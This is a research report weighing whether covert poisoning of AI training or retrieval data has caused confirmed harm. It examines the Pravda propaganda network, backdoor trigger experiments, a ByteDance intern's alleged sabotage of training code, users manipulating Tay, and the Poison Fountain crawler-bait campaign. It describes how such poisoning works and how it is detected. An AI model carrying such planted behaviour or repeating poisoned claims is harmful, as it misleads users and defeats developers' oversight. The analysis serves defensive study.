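Much less is known about whether the network has affected any model's weights. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Digital Forensic Research Lab at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, reports that Common Crawl had archived about 40,000 pages from the network's English-language site by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. A single monthly crawl holds roughly two billion items, so even if all 40,000 pages were in one crawl, they would make up about 0.002% of it.

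DFRLab says that training data "has already been compromised", but its evidence doesn't establish this, because developers filter the archive first. If the network's pages survived filtering at the 5.5% rate that Graf and colleagues measured for pages with comments, about 2,200 would remain. Whole news articles might survive filtering more often than comment pages, or far less often if a developer blocks the sites. TildeOpen's developers blocked them, along with other sites under EU sanctions, and believe they were the first to apply this kind of propaganda filtering to a language model's training data.

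The figure of 250 documents from the experiments by Souly and colleagues, which both DFRLab and Centrum.cz cite, does not settle the matter either. Those experiments used a trigger phrase that appeared nowhere else, whereas false news has to compete with other text on the same subject. If 2,200 surviving articles averaged 500 tokens, they would total 1.1 million tokens, spread across everything the network writes about. About half as many tokens, all about rival companies, shifted Graf and colleagues' largest model by only 2.3 points after instruction training. The network would more plausibly affect a few obscure claims than a model's general view of the war.

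DFRLab could not test this directly. It used the 405-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1 without instruction training, because few models of that size are available in this form. The model's training data ends in December 2023, before most of the Pravda material existed, so DFRLab gave it the opening sentence of a known, older propaganda article and checked whether it could continue the text.

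The model reproduced, almost word for word, a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT that repeated a false story about US biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year. The model could not reproduce anything from Reliable Russian News, part of another Russian influence operation called Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. The archived pages from a Chinese network called Glassbridge were missing their text, which loads only in a browser. The model did reproduce press releases that the same network had published as plain pages.

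This test can confirm that a model trained on a text but can't rule it out. Models memorise repeated passages more readily than passages that appear once in their training data, so Llama may have trained on Doppelgänger articles that it cannot recite. Reciting an article also doesn't show that a model would assert its claims. A model without instruction training continues the text it receives, and the chatbot made from it might still call the laboratory story false.

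The same material can also pass from one route to the other. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that Wikipedia articles and X's Community Notes, corrections that users attach to posts, cited the network as a source.

### Does the network aim at chatbots?

The case for intent rests mainly on how the sites look and behave. The American Sunlight Project found them so hard for people to use that it suspected they existed mainly for automated collection. Its article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, refers more cautiously to the "potential intent" of making chatbots reproduce propaganda. DFRLab adds that the English-language site gives crawlers a directory of its pages, which makes the whole site easy to copy. But ordinary news sites do this too, because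 it helps search engines find them. A network seeking only a higher search ranking would look much the same.

Sadeghi and Blachez quote John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist based in Moscow, who told Russian officials that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". The idea was therefore in circulation, but Dougan was describing a general strategy, and his remark does not establish what the network's operators wanted.

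The clearest written evidence concerns a different organisation, the Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm under US, British and EU sanctions. *Russia's Wiki Warfare Tries to Distort Reality, Documents Show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes 73 leaked documents from the agency. One plan called for 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany and for staff to "train" six AI platforms every month with edited articles. Another proposed a copy of Wikipedia for Armenia before the country's election in June 2026. Most of the files carry no company logo, but European officials and researchers consider them genuine, and Bloomberg News used old internet records to confirm that 42 websites in the leaked screenshots had existed.

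Nobody has shown, however, that the plan to train six AI platforms changed any of their answers. The plan may be partly a sales pitch, because Russian influence operators often exaggerate their success to justify their budgets, as Alyukov and colleagues point out. The Armenian prime minister whom the campaign attacked won the election convincingly.

### The ByteDance intern

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, says that a doctoral intern tampered with the code of an internal training project in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how the company allocated resources (TechNode, 2024). The company dismissed him in August, so the tampering lasted, or went unpunished, for up to about three months. The public has no model from the case to examine.

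The public learned of it only in October, after posts spread on Chinese social media. Fortune (2024) reported that ByteDance then confirmed the dismissal. The posts claimed that the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 graphics processors and cost millions of dollars. ByteDance called this exaggerated and said the intern had not affected its online services or other commercial projects, according to TechNode's first report (2024).

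ByteDance sued the intern in a Beijing district court for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) and a public apology, a sum that Insurance Journal (2024) describes as unusual for a case against an intern. The claim is slightly at odds with the statement that the reported losses were exaggerated, although wasted research time can be expensive even when no product is disrupted. These reports cover the filing of the suit, not a judgment, so the company's account remains an allegation. In December, while the suit was pending, a paper with the intern as first author won an award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, Yicai Global reported.

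By ByteDance's account, the intern altered code, not data, so this was interference with training rather than data poisoning in the narrow sense. It may have only disrupted work, without adding hidden behaviour to any model. The case still matters as an alleged example of the insider threat that Hershkovitz describes, since no filter on web text would have stopped the intern. An insider who tried to plant a backdoor without disrupting colleagues' work might have taken much longer to find.

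### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from conversations, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Users quickly got it to post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. The company apologised and blamed a coordinated attack by some users.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a poor example of latent harm, though writers on poisoning often mention it. Some of its worst posts only repeated what a user had told it to repeat, which required no learning. The users acted openly and wanted others to see the result, so their intent was plain. Anyone on Twitter could read Tay's posts, so Microsoft didn't need to audit its data to discover the problem. If an attacker had made Tay slightly favour one brand of printer, the effect would have been less obvious, and Microsoft might have kept Tay online for months.

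### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, a campaign that began in January 2026, is unusual because its intent is clear. Its organisers openly oppose current AI development and ask website owners to pass deliberately corrupted material, such as code with subtle mistakes, to the programs that collect training data. Nobody has shown that this material changed a model.

Developers can read the campaign's announcement, collect the corrupted material themselves and filter out anything similar. The enormous amount of working code should also dilute the faulty code. Because programmers publish plenty of buggy code by accident, a developer would struggle to tell how much the campaign had contributed if a model's programming did get worse.

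It is also too early to judge. If the gap between data collection and release were as long as Llama 2's, a model trained on pages from January 2026 would come out around November.

### Is there a confirmed case of delayed harm?

None of these episodes is a confirmed case in which covert poisoning of a released model harmed people after a delay. DeepSeek-R1 most resembles one because a hidden flaw went unreported for months after release, but the evidence of an attack is weak. This is consistent with Hershkovitz and Matsuoka's conclusions.

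Incident databases can't settle the question, because a backdoor that nobody has triggered produces no entry. Existing entries may claim more about the cause than the evidence supports. The OECD entry on DeepSeek, which draws on press coverage and includes AI-generated text, describes the flawed code as a direct consequence of the system's use and training. CrowdStrike, which ran the tests, did not reach a firm conclusion about the cause. The monitor carries a disclaimer that its entries don't represent the OECD's official views.

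An episode would count as a confirmed case only if its record included the altered data or weights, the date they were altered, and evidence that someone altered them on purpose and that people who used the model were harmed. The table shows how much of this evidence exists for each episode.

| Case | What somebody changed | Time before notice | Documented harm | Evidence of intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
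| DeepSeek-R1 | Unknown | About eight months after release | Less secure code and refusals in tests | Weak for the insecure code, stronger for the refusals |
| Pravda network, retrieval | Web pages that chatbots search | About eight months between the German site's launch in June 2023 and VIGINUM's exposure of the network | False claims in answers to test questions | Strong for spreading propaganda, moderate for targeting chatbots |
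| Pravda network, training | Pages in Common Crawl, with no known effect on weights | Common Crawl held few of the English pages until November 2024, and DFRLab published its audit in April 2026 | None shown | The same as for retrieval |
| ByteDance | Training code, according to the company | Up to about three months | Disruption to one internal project, according to the company | An allegation, with a stated motive |
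| Tay | Messages to a chatbot that learned from users | Less than a day | Offensive public posts | Clear, because users acted openly |
| Poison Fountain | Corrupted material offered to crawlers | None, because the organisers announced it | None shown | Declared by the organisers |
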